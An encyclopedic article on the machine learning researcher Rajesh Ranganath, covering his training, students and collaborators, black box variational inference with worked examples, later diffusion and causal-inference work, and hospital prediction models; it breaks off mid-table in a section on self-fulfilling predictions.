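# Rajesh Ranganath: career and research in probabilistic machine learning

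## Education, appointments and research group

Rajesh Ranganath is an associate professor of computer science and data science at New York University (NYU), where he researches machine learning. His best-known work is black box variational inference, a general-purpose algorithm for estimating the hidden quantities in a statistical model, published with Sean Gerrish and David Blei in 2014. Much of his later research is on medicine, particularly when prediction models can safely guide care and when they have learned patterns that fail outside the hospital where they were trained. In recent years he has also studied how language models and other generative models learn from human preferences and rewards. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 69 entries from 2009 to 2026 on its page *Ranganath, Rajesh*.

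### Stanford and the first papers

Ranganath earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford University. According to Princeton Computer Science, his supervisors there were Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, and Dan Jurafsky, a computational linguist. He published work with each of them in 2009.

With Honglak Lee, Roger Grosse and Ng, he published a paper on convolutional deep belief networks. A deep belief network is a stack of layers, each of which learns to represent patterns in the layer below without needing labels. The convolutional version applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, which keeps the number of values to learn manageable for large images. According to Ranganath's own page, the paper won the award for best application paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. *Communications of the ACM*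 published a version as a research highlight in 2011.

Ranganath, Jurafsky and Dan McFarland analysed speech recorded on speed-dates and tried to detect each speaker's style from it. One of their two 2009 papers dealt with flirting and how people misperceive it, and a longer article in 2013 covered friendly, flirtatious, awkward and assertive speech. Ranganath did not continue working on the subject. Before graduate school, he worked as a software engineer at AMA Capital Management.

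### The Princeton doctorate

He entered Princeton's doctoral programme in computer science in 2011 and worked under David Blei, a specialist in probabilistic modelling who later moved to Columbia University. His fellowships included one from the US defence department's NDSEG programme and a $35,000 Siebel Scholars award. In 2015 he won the Jacobus Fellowship, Princeton's highest honour for doctoral students. Princeton Computer Science's *Rajesh Ranganath wins Jacobus Fellowship* (2015) credited him with several methods for finding patterns in large data sets, including black box variational inference. In his nomination, Blei called him "the best graduate student I have ever worked with". The two continued to publish together after Ranganath completed his degree.

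Ranganath's thesis changed focus before he finished it. Princeton University's *Four win Jacobus Fellowship, top graduate student honor* (2016) gave a working title that began with "Probabilistic Latent Variable Models" and included solving problems in clinical medicine among its aims. Ranganath said at the time that he hoped to become a professor, develop new statistical methods and advance medicine through large datasets. The final version, *Black Box Variational Inference* (Ranganath, 2017), is 164 pages long and dated 26 September 2017. It centres on the algorithm and presents medicine and neuroscience as fields where people had already used it.

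A small example illustrates the problem that the thesis addresses. Suppose that one in ten patients who come to a clinic with a cough has pneumonia, that 80% of the patients with pneumonia have a fever, and that 20% of the others do. These three numbers define a *generative model*, a probability model of how data arise. One can sample a new patient from it by drawing first whether the patient has pneumonia and then, with the matching probability, whether the patient has a fever. If the clinic records temperatures but never confirms a diagnosis, pneumonia is a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable that one has to infer from the data.

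Now a patient arrives with a fever. Of every 100 patients, 8 have both pneumonia and a fever, and 18 have a fever without pneumonia, so the chance that this patient has pneumonia is 8 in 26, or about 31%. This distribution (31% pneumonia, 69% no pneumonia) is the *posterior*, the probability distribution of the latent variable given the data.

Here the calculation needs only two terms. A model with thirty yes-or-no latent variables already has about a billion combinations to add up, and models of real medical records have far more variables than that, many of them continuous. Variational inference gives up on the exact answer. It takes a family of simpler distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior, so that a hopeless sum becomes an optimization problem. The usual measure of closeness is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For an approximation q and a posterior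 p over the possible values z of the latent variable, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [ q(z) / p(z) ],

where the sum runs over all values of z. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. Take a careless approximation that treats the feverish patient as certainly free of pneumonia. With natural logarithms, KL(q ‖ p) is log(1/0.69), about 0.37, which is a modest penalty. In the other order, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because p gives 31% to a possibility that q rules out altogether. Variational inference in its standard form minimizes the first quantity, so its approximations can ignore a real possibility at a small price.

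Before Ranganath's thesis, researchers generally had to work out the mathematics of this optimization separately for each model, and for many models they could not. Black box variational inference needs only samples from the approximation and the ability to evaluate the model.

### Columbia, MIT and New York University

After his doctorate, Ranganath became a postdoctoral researcher in the Department of Statistics at Columbia, where Blei was already a professor. He was also a research affiliate at MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, according to *Black Box Variational Inference*, MIT CSAIL's notice of a talk he gave at the invitation of MIT researcher David Sontag. The postdoc seems to have been short, since his next post began only about three months after the date on his thesis. NYU Computer Science's *News & Events* announced that he would join as an assistant professor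 in January 2018.

At NYU he is on the faculty of both computer science, in the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, and the Center for Data Science. He is almost certainly an associate professor now, although NYU's web pages disagree about his rank. The Center for Data Science lists him as associate professor on its profile page, *Rajesh Ranganath*, and on its *Joint Faculty* page, which is recent enough to include an appointment that starts in September 2026. Courant's profile page, also titled *Rajesh Ranganath*, still lists him as assistant professor, as does his own page, whose newest papers date from 2022.

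Ranganath won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation in 2022. The foundation gives these awards to junior faculty who combine research with teaching. NYU Courant's *Rajesh Ranganath has been awarded with NSF CAREER award* still refers to him as an assistant professor, so the promotion came later. He also received two awards from AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics: a notable paper award in 2023 and the Test of Time Award in 2024 for the black box paper.

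Ranganath collaborates with NYU Langone Health, the university's hospital system, and also holds a faculty title there. The hospital's page *Rajesh Ranganath, PhD* lists him as an assistant professor in the Department of Population Health. Either his two appointments carry different ranks or the page has not been updated since his promotion.

### Students

Rajesh Ranganath's group works across Courant, the Center for Data Science and NYU Langone. Its research includes causal inference, which distinguishes a treatment's effects on a patient from mere correlations; survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as a heart attack or hospital discharge; and robustness, which is whether a model still works when conditions change. Aahlad Puli worked on robustness.

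Puli earned a master's degree at NYU and worked for a year as a software developer in biomedical informatics at Columbia before starting his doctorate under Ranganath in September 2018. He finished in September 2024. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Aahlad Manas Puli* lists a dissertation title beginning "Unlocking AI Outside the Training Distribution". According to Puli (2025), the dissertation won the Janet Fabri Prize for the computer science department's most outstanding dissertation. He stayed at NYU as a faculty fellow at the Center for Data Science.

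His central topic involves *spurious correlations*, which are links between an input feature and the label that hold in the training data but can change elsewhere. For example, a model might be trained to detect pneumonia using equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, where 90% of the images from the first hospital and 10% from the second show pneumonia. If the first hospital's scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of every image, the mark is correlated with pneumonia in these data, although it has nothing to do with the disease. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever it finds the mark will be right 90% of the time. At a clinic with the same scanner, where only 10% of images show pneumonia, the model will predict pneumonia for everyone and be right 10% of the time.

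The images also contain a stable feature, the cloudy patches in the lungs, which indicate pneumonia wherever the patient is. *Shortcut learning* occurs when the model relies on the mark although it could have used the patches. The spurious correlation is in the data, but a model trained on that data doesn't necessarily learn to rely on it. The example is simplified, but Ranganath's group has found hospital-specific artifacts in chest X-rays that had this effect.

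Ranganath and the physicist Kyle Cranmer jointly supervised Lily Zhang, a doctoral student at the Center for Data Science and a DeepMind Fellow. NYU Center for Data Science's *Lily Zhang* lists her interests as generalization, the calibration of uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs unlike anything in the training data. She and Ranganath later worked on preference learning, which trains models on human choices between pairs of outputs.

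Mark Goldstein came to the group with a bachelor's degree in music. He did his doctorate with Ranganath and Thomas Wies from 2018 to August 2025 (Goldstein, 2025). His papers with Ranganath began with survival analysis and moved towards diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise. In September 2025 he became a research fellow at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, where he has continued to work on generative models (Simons Foundation, *Mark Goldstein*).

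Neil Jethani completed a combined medical degree and doctorate at NYU between 2016 and 2024. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists Ranganath and Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs of NYU Langone as his advisers. His thesis used interpretable models to look for signs of disease in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. He also wrote a 2023 paper with Adriel Saporta and Ranganath that examined how methods for explaining a model's predictions can leak the label into the explanation.

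The group's page also lists Wanqian Yang, Boyang Yu, Hao Zhang and Xintian Han as doctoral students. Yu has worked on measuring impairment after a stroke with models trained only on healthy people, and Zhang on predicting a dangerous drug side effect from electrocardiograms. Han has written about survival analysis and about how easily small, deliberate changes to an electrocardiogram can fool a model. Han's entry may be out of date, as his latest paper with Ranganath in ML Anthology is from 2022.

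NYU Center for Data Science's *PhD Students* lists a newer cohort. Ranganath is the sole adviser of Carmel Pe'er. He co-advises Sara Dragutinovic with Jonathan Niles-Weed, Diego Herrero Quevedo with Carlos Fernandez-Granda, and Rachel Springer with Jaume Vives-i-Bastida. Joint supervision has been common in the group from early on, often with an adviser from another field.

Three other people have repeatedly co-authored the group's papers. Mukund Sudarshan worked with Ranganath on statistical tests of which variables matter for an outcome, and Raghav Singhal worked with him on diffusion models. Besides the paper on explanations, Saporta led one on learning from several kinds of data at once.

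### Long-term collaborators

Blei is Ranganath's earliest lasting collaborator from the Princeton years onward. ML Anthology lists their joint papers from 2013 to 2018, mostly on variational inference and the models it makes practical. Ranganath's early medical work grew out of the same period. In 2015 he and Blei published a paper on predicting the progression of chronic kidney disease with Adler Perotte and Noémie Elhadad, who study medical records at Columbia. Survival analysis became his main shared topic with both Columbia researchers. After Ranganath moved to NYU, Perotte kept publishing with him on survival models and causal estimation up to 2021. In 2025 Ranganath and Elhadad co-wrote a medical informatics article with many others.

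At NYU Langone, his closest collaborators have been Aphinyanaphongs and the cardiologist Lior Jankelson. He has worked with Aphinyanaphongs on prediction models for use in the hospital, including one for patients with COVID-19, and on explaining what such models do. His work with Jankelson concerns electrocardiograms. All three worked on the drug side-effect model, which Zhang led and the group published in 2024.

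Wouter van Amsterdam has been Ranganath's main collaborator on causal questions in cancer care. In their first papers together, from 2022 and 2023, they studied how to estimate a treatment's effect on an individual patient when randomized trials are too small or do not exist. They then studied the harm that an accurate prediction can do once doctors act on it. In 2025, they also published work with Yoav Wald and others on estimating the effects of choosing both what treatment to give and when.

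Kyunghyun Cho, a colleague in both of Ranganath's NYU departments, sat on Puli's dissertation committee. Cho and Ranganath co-wrote a 2024 paper with Zhang, Angelica Chen and others on whether preference learning teaches language models to rank outputs the way people do. They also co-wrote a 2025 paper on neural processes, models that learn to make predictions from a few examples.

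## Black box variational inference and the automation of inference

Before 2014, formulas for variational inference existed only for models whose distributions combined in mathematically convenient ways. Changing one distribution in such a model could make the formulas unusable. Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei (2014) wanted an algorithm that stays the same when the model changes. In black box variational inference (BBVI), the user writes a function that evaluates the model, and a shared library performs the inference.

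### The objective and its gradient

The KL divergence between the approximation q and the posterior contains the posterior itself, which nobody can compute, so practitioners maximize a different quantity, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

ELBO(λ) = E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z; λ) ].

Here x is the data, z the latent variables and λ the adjustable parameters of q. E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. The joint probability p(x, z) is usually easy to evaluate even when the posterior is not. In the clinic example above, the joint probability is 8 in 100, the share of patients who have both pneumonia and a fever.

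The ELBO and the KL divergence add up to log p(x), the log probability of the data. Since log p(x) does not depend on λ, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO is larger when the approximation puts its probability on values of z that explain the data well, and the second is larger when the approximation spreads its probability out.

To climb the ELBO one needs its gradient, which is awkward because λ also determines the distribution that the average runs over. The identity ∇q = q ∇log q gets around this and turns the gradient back into an average over q:

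∇ELBO = E_q[ ∇log q(z; λ) × (log p(x, z) − log q(z; λ)) ].

(Differentiating the second log q produces one more term, but it averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one.) Statisticians call ∇log q the *score function*. It is the direction in which λ has to move to make the sampled z more likely. The algorithm only has to evaluate log p(x, z) and never needs the model's derivatives. It draws samples from q, averages the expression in the brackets over them, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The score function depends only on the type of approximation, so a library can store it once and reuse it for any model.

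Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei credited David Wingate and Theophane Weber with independently developing a similar procedure in 2013. It included a term to reduce the noise but no rule for setting that term.

A very small model shows how the noise arises. Let z be 0 or 1, with p(x, z=1) = 0.3 and p(x, z=0) = 0.1. The posterior probability of z=1 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the algorithm should find this value. Let q, the approximation's probability that z=1, start at 0.5, and let λ be its logit, log[q/(1−q)], which starts at 0. The score is then 1−q = 0.5 for a sample of z=1 and −q = −0.5 for a sample of z=0. The two possible single-sample gradients are

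- z=1: 0.5 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.255
- z=0: −0.5 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.805

Each estimate occurs half the time, so their mean is 0.275, the exact gradient. This is positive, so q should rise, but a single sample of z=1 gives an estimate with the wrong sign. With a step size of 1, that sample moves q down to 0.44, whereas the exact gradient would move it up to 0.57.

When q reaches 0.75, the KL divergence is zero, so the ELBO equals log p(x) and the mean gradient is zero. But the single-sample gradients are still about −0.229 and 0.687, and this noise keeps pushing q away from 0.75 unless the steps shrink.

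### Reducing the variance

The noise is far worse in a model with thousands of latent variables. To reduce it, Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei used two techniques that don't require a new derivation for each model.

*Rao-Blackwellization* replaces a random quantity with its average over the variables that don't matter for it. BBVI typically uses a *mean-field* approximation, which treats all the latent variables as independent and gives each its own parameters. For the parameters of one variable z_i, the terms of log p(x, z) that do not involve z_i add noise to the gradient but contribute nothing on average, so the algorithm drops them. In a model of hospital patients, for example, the update for one patient's latent state can leave out every other patient's lab results.

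A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. If f is the single-sample gradient and h the score, which always averages to zero, then f − a·h has the same mean as f for any number a. The variance is smallest at

a = Cov(f, h) / Var(h),

which the algorithm estimates from a few samples.

In the example above, the best a is about −1.06. A sample of z=1 then gives −0.255 + 0.530 = 0.275, and a sample of z=0 gives 0.805 − 0.530 = 0.275. Both equal the exact gradient, so the noise is gone. Before the subtraction, log p − log q was negative for both values of z, so every sample pushed q away from the value drawn. Subtracting −1.06, the average of the two, makes a sample push q toward the value drawn if it is better than average and away from it if it is worse. The noise cancels completely because z has only two values. In larger models, a control variate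 removes part of the noise.

### The test on kidney patients

Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei tried the method on the records of 976 patients with chronic kidney disease at a Columbia University clinic, using 803 for training and 173 for testing. The patients made about 33,000 visits at irregular intervals, and at each visit doctors ordered a subset of 17 lab measurements. The researchers wanted to summarize each visit with a few positive latent factors that might indicate the patient's health.

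They compared BBVI with Metropolis-Hastings because it requires similarly little work from the user. Metropolis-Hastings explores the posterior by proposing random moves and accepting or rejecting each one. The plain version failed on this model, so they used a variant that updates the variables in turn (Metropolis-Hastings within Gibbs). They gave each method 20 hours. BBVI reached better predictions of held-out measurements, and did so sooner, although it overfitted slightly towards the end. The sampler slowed considerably after about five hours. The comparison did not include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a stronger sampler that needs the model's derivatives.

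Rao-Blackwellization cut the variance of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, and control variates cut it further. Without either, the algorithm made little progress in the time available.

The team also fitted four versions of the model, none of which had standard update formulas. The table gives their log predictive likelihoods, where higher is better.

| Weights linking factors to lab values | Visits treated separately | Visits linked over time |
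|---|---|---|
| Positive only | −146 | −132 |
| Positive or negative | −31.2 | −30.0 |

Linking a patient's visits over time helped in both rows. Allowing negative weights helped much more, probably because some lab values fall when others rise, which a model with only positive weights cannot represent. Without black box variational inference, approximating the posterior of any one of these models would be "a project in itself", in the paper's words, and a researcher who had to derive an algorithm for each version might never have made the comparison.

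### Deeper models and better approximations

Ranganath, Tang and colleagues (2014) used BBVI in *Deep Exponential Families* to fit a class of models that would have been very laborious to fit by hand. A deep exponential family is a stack of layers of latent variables. The variables in the top layer come from a fixed distribution, and each variable below comes from a distribution whose parameters depend on a weighted sum of the layer above, much as in a neural network. The distributions can be any in the exponential family, a broad group that includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions. The lowest layer generates the data.

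When the data are text, the lowest layer represents topics, which make certain words more frequent, the second represents groups of topics, and the third represents broader concepts. In a model of 166,000 *New York Times* articles, one third-layer concept was recognizably government, and the groups beneath it corresponded to the judiciary, the legislature and the executive.

The team measured predictions on held-out words by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On the *Times* articles, a three-layer model with gamma variables did better, at 2,251, than its one-layer version (2,525), the standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (2,717), and a neural network model (2,496). But models with yes-or-no latent variables got worse on the same articles when they had more than one layer, from 2,343 to 2,653 with two layers and 2,507 with three.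 One model took about three and a half days to converge fully, at about 30 seconds per iteration on a 32-core machine and around 10,000 iterations, though most of the improvement came in the first 17 hours or so.

Some of the trouble with depth came from the mean-field approximation q, which treats the latent variables as independent even though they depend heavily on each other in a layered model. In *Hierarchical Variational Models*, Ranganath, Tran and Blei (2015) addressed this by putting a distribution on the mean-field parameters. The method draws all the parameters together, then draws each latent variable using its own parameters. The latent variables are still independent given the parameters, which keeps the computation low, but they can be strongly correlated when averaged over the parameters. Because log q no longer has a formula, the method optimizes a further lower bound that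 uses a second, learned distribution.

Across twelve deep exponential families fitted to text, the hierarchical variational approximation lowered perplexity by an average of 180 points compared with mean-field, and did worse in only one case. About four-fifths of the total gain came from the four Poisson models with more than one layer. For single-layer models the difference was small, between 1 and 65 points, so the hierarchical approximation helps mainly when the dependence between latent variables is strong.

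### The rival gradient and the problem of reliability

Kingma and Welling published a different solution to the same problem in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), a few weeks before the BBVI preprint appeared. They considered the score-function gradient but rejected it because its variance was too high for their purposes. Their alternative, the *reparameterization gradient*, writes a normally distributed latent variable as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The randomness no longer depends on μ and σ, so a computer can differentiate through the model. Unlike the score-function gradient, which uses only the value of log p at the sampled points, the reparameterization gradient also uses the slope, and in practice it is usually much less noisy.

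Reparameterization, however, requires derivatives with respect to the latent variables, which don't exist for discrete variables such as the two-valued z in the example above or the counts in a Poisson layer. In their hierarchical models, Ranganath, Tran and Blei therefore used reparameterization gradients for the continuous parameters and score function gradients for the discrete latent variables.

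Ranganath also helped to build a widely available tool that uses the rival gradient. Kucukelbir, Ranganath and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Variational Inference in Stan*, added variational inference to Stan, a language in which statisticians write probability models. The user supplies a model and a data set and does not have to choose the approximation. The software transforms each latent variable so that it can take any real value (a positive quantity becomes its logarithm), fits a normal distribution to the transformed variables and transforms the result back. The latent variables must be continuous, so the user has to sum out any discrete ones. The method fitted a mixture model to a collection of 250,000 images in about two hours. On a sample of 1,000 images, it was orders of magnitude faster than Stan's default sampler. On simpler regression models, the two reached the same accuracy.

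The reparameterization gradient has since become the default for differentiable models, according to Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference*. They list Stan, PyMC, Pyro and Turing among the packages that use it, and they also call this version BBVI. The original gradient is still used where derivatives are unavailable. *Multifidelity variational inference for derivative-free PDE-constrained inverse problems* (2026), for example, uses it to infer the unknown inputs of physical simulations that don't provide gradients.

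Neither gradient guarantees a good answer. Domke (2019), in *Provable Smoothness Guarantees for Black-Box Variational Inference*, noted that the method "can and does fail to find the optimum". Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference*, still considered its optimization unreliable and dependent on expert tuning, a serious complaint about a method meant to spare its users expert work. Their framework lowers the step size automatically and stops when the expected gain in accuracy no longer justifies the computing time.

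Giordano, Ingram and Broderick (2024), in *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective*, removed the noise instead by drawing the random samples once and keeping them fixed. This turns the task into an ordinary optimization problem with a clear stopping point. On real problems, their method found good solutions with default settings where Stan's method did not, but it fails when the approximation is too flexible.

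Proofs that the method converges came late as well. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference*, gave the first guarantee for the algorithm as people actually run it. They also found that a common way of keeping the approximation's scale positive can slow convergence. Further results followed quickly:

- Kim, Ma and Gardner (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference*, proved that with suitable control variates the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, provided that the approximating family contains the true posterior.
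- Kim, Campbell and colleagues proved that for mean-field approximations the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables. Going from a thousand variables to a million roughly doubles that factor.
- *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) extended guarantees to the final values that the optimizer reaches.

These proofs are less relevant to the 2014 algorithm than their titles suggest. The 2023 guarantee explicitly excludes the score-function gradient, which the 2014 algorithm uses, and the 2025 result is also for the reparameterization gradient. The fastest rates also assume a posterior with a single peak, which rules out many mixture models. Even the best member of the variational family can be a poor approximation, since a perfectly optimized mean-field q still misses every correlation between latent variables.

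The 2014 paper nevertheless won the 2024 AISTATS *Test of Time Award*, which recognizes a ten-year-old paper with a prominent impact on the field. Its gradient estimator is now used mostly as a fallback, but its proposal that users write the model and general software do the inference has lasted much better.

### The same aim in diffusion models and causal inference

Ranganath later took up a similar problem in diffusion models, where each new process for turning data into noise used to need its own mathematical analysis before anyone could train a model with it. *Where to Diffuse, How to Diffuse, and How to Get Back* (Singhal, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2023) gave a general training recipe for linear processes, including those that add auxiliary variables to the data. With this recipe, researchers could learn the noising process instead of choosing it in advance. *What's the Score?* (2024),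 by the same three researchers, extended automated training to nonlinear processes, for which the usual formulas are not available. It used short stretches of the process, over which a simple approximation is accurate enough.

Users of diffusion models often want outputs with a particular property, such as images that closely match a prompt. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (ICML 2025), by Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, including Ranganath, presents a way to get such outputs without retraining the model. The method, Feynman-Kac steering, generates several images in parallel. At intermediate steps, it scores each unfinished image by how good the final result is likely to be, then copies the promising ones and discards the others. The reward function used for scoring can be a black box, because the method needs only its value, not its gradient.

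A steered model with 0.8 billion parameters followed prompts better than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion when the steering used a reward trained on human preferences. Like KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the method targets a version of the original model's distribution reweighted towards high reward, but it requires extra computation each time it generates an image. It also depends on the original model producing some promising candidates.

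Ranganath's work on flow maps, published at ICLR in 2026, aims to make generation faster. A diffusion model normally needs many small steps to turn noise into an image. A flow map learns to jump directly from one point in that process to a much later one, so a few steps can be enough.

*Black Box Causal Inference* (2025), by Bynum, Puli and colleagues, including Ranganath, extends the idea to estimating treatment effects. Statisticians have spent decades designing separate estimators for different causal problems. With this method, the researcher instead simulates many data sets in which the true effect is known, trains a neural network to predict the effect from a whole data set, and uses the trained network as the estimator. In the team's experiments, it was accurate on several standard problems and on some for which few estimators exist.

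The assumptions are now built into the simulator. If doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients and the data do not record how sick each patient was, a network trained on simulations without such hidden differences will get the drug's effect wrong, however well it was trained.

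## Clinical prediction and its failures

Ranganath's early medical papers used automated inference to predict disease from hospital records, which are plentiful but badly incomplete. At NYU he helped build prediction models for hospital wards and began to study how an accurate model can still lead doctors to worse decisions.

### Heart disease and hospital records

Drugs can lower the risk of coronary heart disease but have side effects, so doctors use risk scores to decide who should take them. The statistical methods behind these scores usually measure time from a shared starting point, such as entry into a trial. Hospital records have no such point, since one patient's record may begin years before any illness and another's during a heart attack.

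In *Deep Survival Analysis* (2016), Ranganath, Perotte and colleagues instead labelled each month of a patient's record with the time remaining until the first sign of heart disease. If a patient had shown no sign by the last visit, the researchers knew only that the disease, if it ever came, would come later.

Their model was a deep exponential family, the layered latent variable model from Ranganath's Princeton years, and they fitted it with black box methods and reparameterization gradients. The latent variables generate everything in a given month, including lab results, vital signs, drugs, diagnoses and the time to the event, so the model can make a prediction from whichever measurements exist. A standard risk score, by contrast, needs a full set of cholesterol and blood pressure readings, and only 11.8% of the patients had even one month with all of them.

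The model computes a time scale λ from the latent variables, and the probability that t years pass without an event is exp(−(t/λ)²). The probability of five event-free years is about 78% if λ is 10 years and about 37% if λ is 5 years. A five-year record without heart disease therefore pushes the model towards a larger λ, even though nobody knows when or whether the disease will occur.

The team used the records of 313,000 patients at Columbia University Medical Center and kept 25,000 for testing. They compared the model with the Framingham score, a points table from 1998 that uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. They measured *concordance*, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Guessing gives 50%. The Framingham score reached 65.6%, and the model's six results ranged from 69.4% to 73.1%,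 depending on the number of latent variables. The top figure slightly overstates the model's performance because it was chosen as the best result on the test patients.

Much of the gap probably comes from missing data. The Framingham score had a concordance of 73% for men and 77% for women in the carefully collected study data used to develop it. The new model's advantage was that it could handle ordinary records.

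### Prediction models at NYU Langone

In 2019 Kexin Huang, Jaan Altosaar and Ranganath published ClinicalBERT, a language model that predicts from doctors' notes whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The models that followed at NYU Langone mostly used measurements.

In the spring of 2020, the hospital needed beds for COVID-19 patients, and its clinical leaders wanted to know who could safely go home. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that Ranganath helped build to identify these patients. It predicted whether a patient would go 96 hours without dying, entering intensive care, needing substantial oxygen support or coming back after discharge.

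The team first trained complex models on 65 variables from 3,345 hospitalizations. They then tested which variables still added information once the others were known, and settled on a logistic regression with 13 features. Average precision fell only from 90.3% to 88.6%, and the simpler model could run inside the hospital's record system and show doctors what contributed to each score.

The model then ran live for 474 further hospitalizations, with a new score every half hour. Patients with a green score, meaning low risk, had a favourable outcome 93.3% of the time, and green scores covered 68% of the favourable cases. (The paper's abstract gives this sensitivity as 41%, but 41% is the share of all predictions that were green.)

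The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.95 on the earlier test data, but those data included patients already on heavy oxygen support, who were easy to classify. Without them it was 0.78, which is a fairer measure of the model's value because the excluded patients would not have been sent home anyway.

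Major, Jones and colleagues, a team that did not include Ranganath, then ran a randomized trial to test whether the score helped (*Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge*, 2022). They enrolled 1,010 patients and showed doctors the scores for about half of them. After the first green score, the median stay was 3.18 days when doctors could see the scores and 3.23 days when they could not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths and returns to hospital did not differ detectably either.

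Few doctors used the score, which is part of the explanation. At one hospital, only five of the 22 general physicians who regularly treated COVID-19 patients had added it to their patient lists. Some low-risk patients were also not ready to leave, because they were waiting for a nursing home place or had been admitted for something other than COVID-19.

Some common drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of the heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and recover, and this can set off a dangerous rhythm. QTNet, a 2024 model that Hao Zhang and others in Rajesh Ranganath's group built with Jankelson, estimates this risk from an electrocardiogram taken before the patient starts the drug. On 44,386 test patients it had an AUC of 0.802, better than models that used only known risk factors, only the electrocardiogram or only the patient's initial QT interval. It also outperformed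 these models at a separate set of suburban clinics.

Other groups have since worked on the same problem. The review *From Molecules to Machines* (2026) describes a model by Jing and colleagues with an AUC of 0.859 at another health system, although AUCs from different populations are not directly comparable. According to the review, nobody has yet reported a prospective study of whether this or similar models change prescriptions and improve outcomes.

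*Development and external validation of a dynamic risk score for early prediction* (Hu, Lui and colleagues, 2024) describes CShock, which Ranganath helped develop for patients in cardiac intensive care. Every hour, it estimates a patient's risk of cardiogenic shock, a condition that stops the heart from pumping enough blood and kills 30% to 50% of those who develop it. Physicians reviewed the records of 1,500 patients in a public database and found that 204 had gone into shock. Because there were so few cases, the team first trained CShock's neural network to predict deaths in intensive care generally, which raised the AUC for shock from 0.750 to 0.821.

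A version with fewer inputs scored 0.800 on 131 NYU patients, 25 of whom had shock. With so few patients, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. At a threshold that caught about three-quarters of the cases in the original data, two out of three alarms were false. Hu and colleagues also warned that doctors may order certain tests because they already suspect shock, in which case the model partly detects their suspicion, which is of little use as an early warning.

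CShock's reputation is slightly better than its evidence supports. *AI-Based Predictive Models for Cardiogenic Shock in STEMI* (2025), by another group, credits it with outperforming traditional scores, but Hu and colleagues could not compare it with the closest existing score because their data lacked several of that score's inputs. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026), a review that covers a newer shock model, concludes that researchers still need prospective studies to find out whether such predictions help patients.

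### How accurate models mislead

A model can have a high AUC on test data and still rely on the wrong evidence. In a 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper, Xintian Han and others in Rajesh Ranganath's group altered electrocardiograms so that a model for detecting irregular heart rhythms misclassified them. Earlier methods, designed to fool image classifiers, left jagged traces in electrocardiograms that no heart would produce. Han's team made the changes smooth enough that human experts could not see them. Someone would have to alter a recording deliberately, so the danger is greatest where people gain from a wrong diagnosis, such as in insurance claims.

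A model can pick up a spurious correlation even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined four public collections of chest X-rays and trained models for nine labels. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy for the group of patients the model handles worst. A model that relies on the scanner mark in the earlier example is wrong about every healthy patient from the first hospital, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

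In 43% of the settings, adding a second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy across the two hospitals. This can happen when a disease is more common at one hospital, because mixing the two sets then introduces a spurious correlation between hospital and disease, even though the extra images make the training data more like the test data. Balancing the data removed the problem in only some cases. Ranganath's group has also changed the training itself, with methods such as NURD and margin control, which the next section explains.

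A doctor can ignore a model's prediction if an accurate explanation shows that the model relied on a scanner mark. Many explanation methods pick out the inputs that mattered most to the prediction. Researchers often test these methods by giving only those inputs to a second model and measuring how well it predicts the label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) found that this test can favour misleading explanations.

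The problem occurs with methods that explain one particular label. Suppose an X-ray contains a cloudy patch that suggests pneumonia and several features that count against it. A method that explains the label "pneumonia" may show the patch and leave out the rest, which makes the second model more confident than the whole image would justify. In the experiments, the selected inputs predicted the label better than the full set did. Selection only removes information from the input, so the extra information had to come from the label. The team found that errors in the second model were too small to account for the difference. Methods that explain the predicted probabilities of all the labels together did not leak information about the label in this way.

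### Self-fulfilling predictions

A model can also predict accurately for every group of patients and still do harm. In an invented example, a hospital treats all its patients with a certain disease, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. With treatment, 50% of group A and 30% of group B die. A model trained on these records correctly flags group A as high risk. Because the treatment is unpleasant, the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook. It stops treating group A, and deaths in that group rise to 70%.

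| | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Share of all deaths that are in A | Share of all survivors who are in B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
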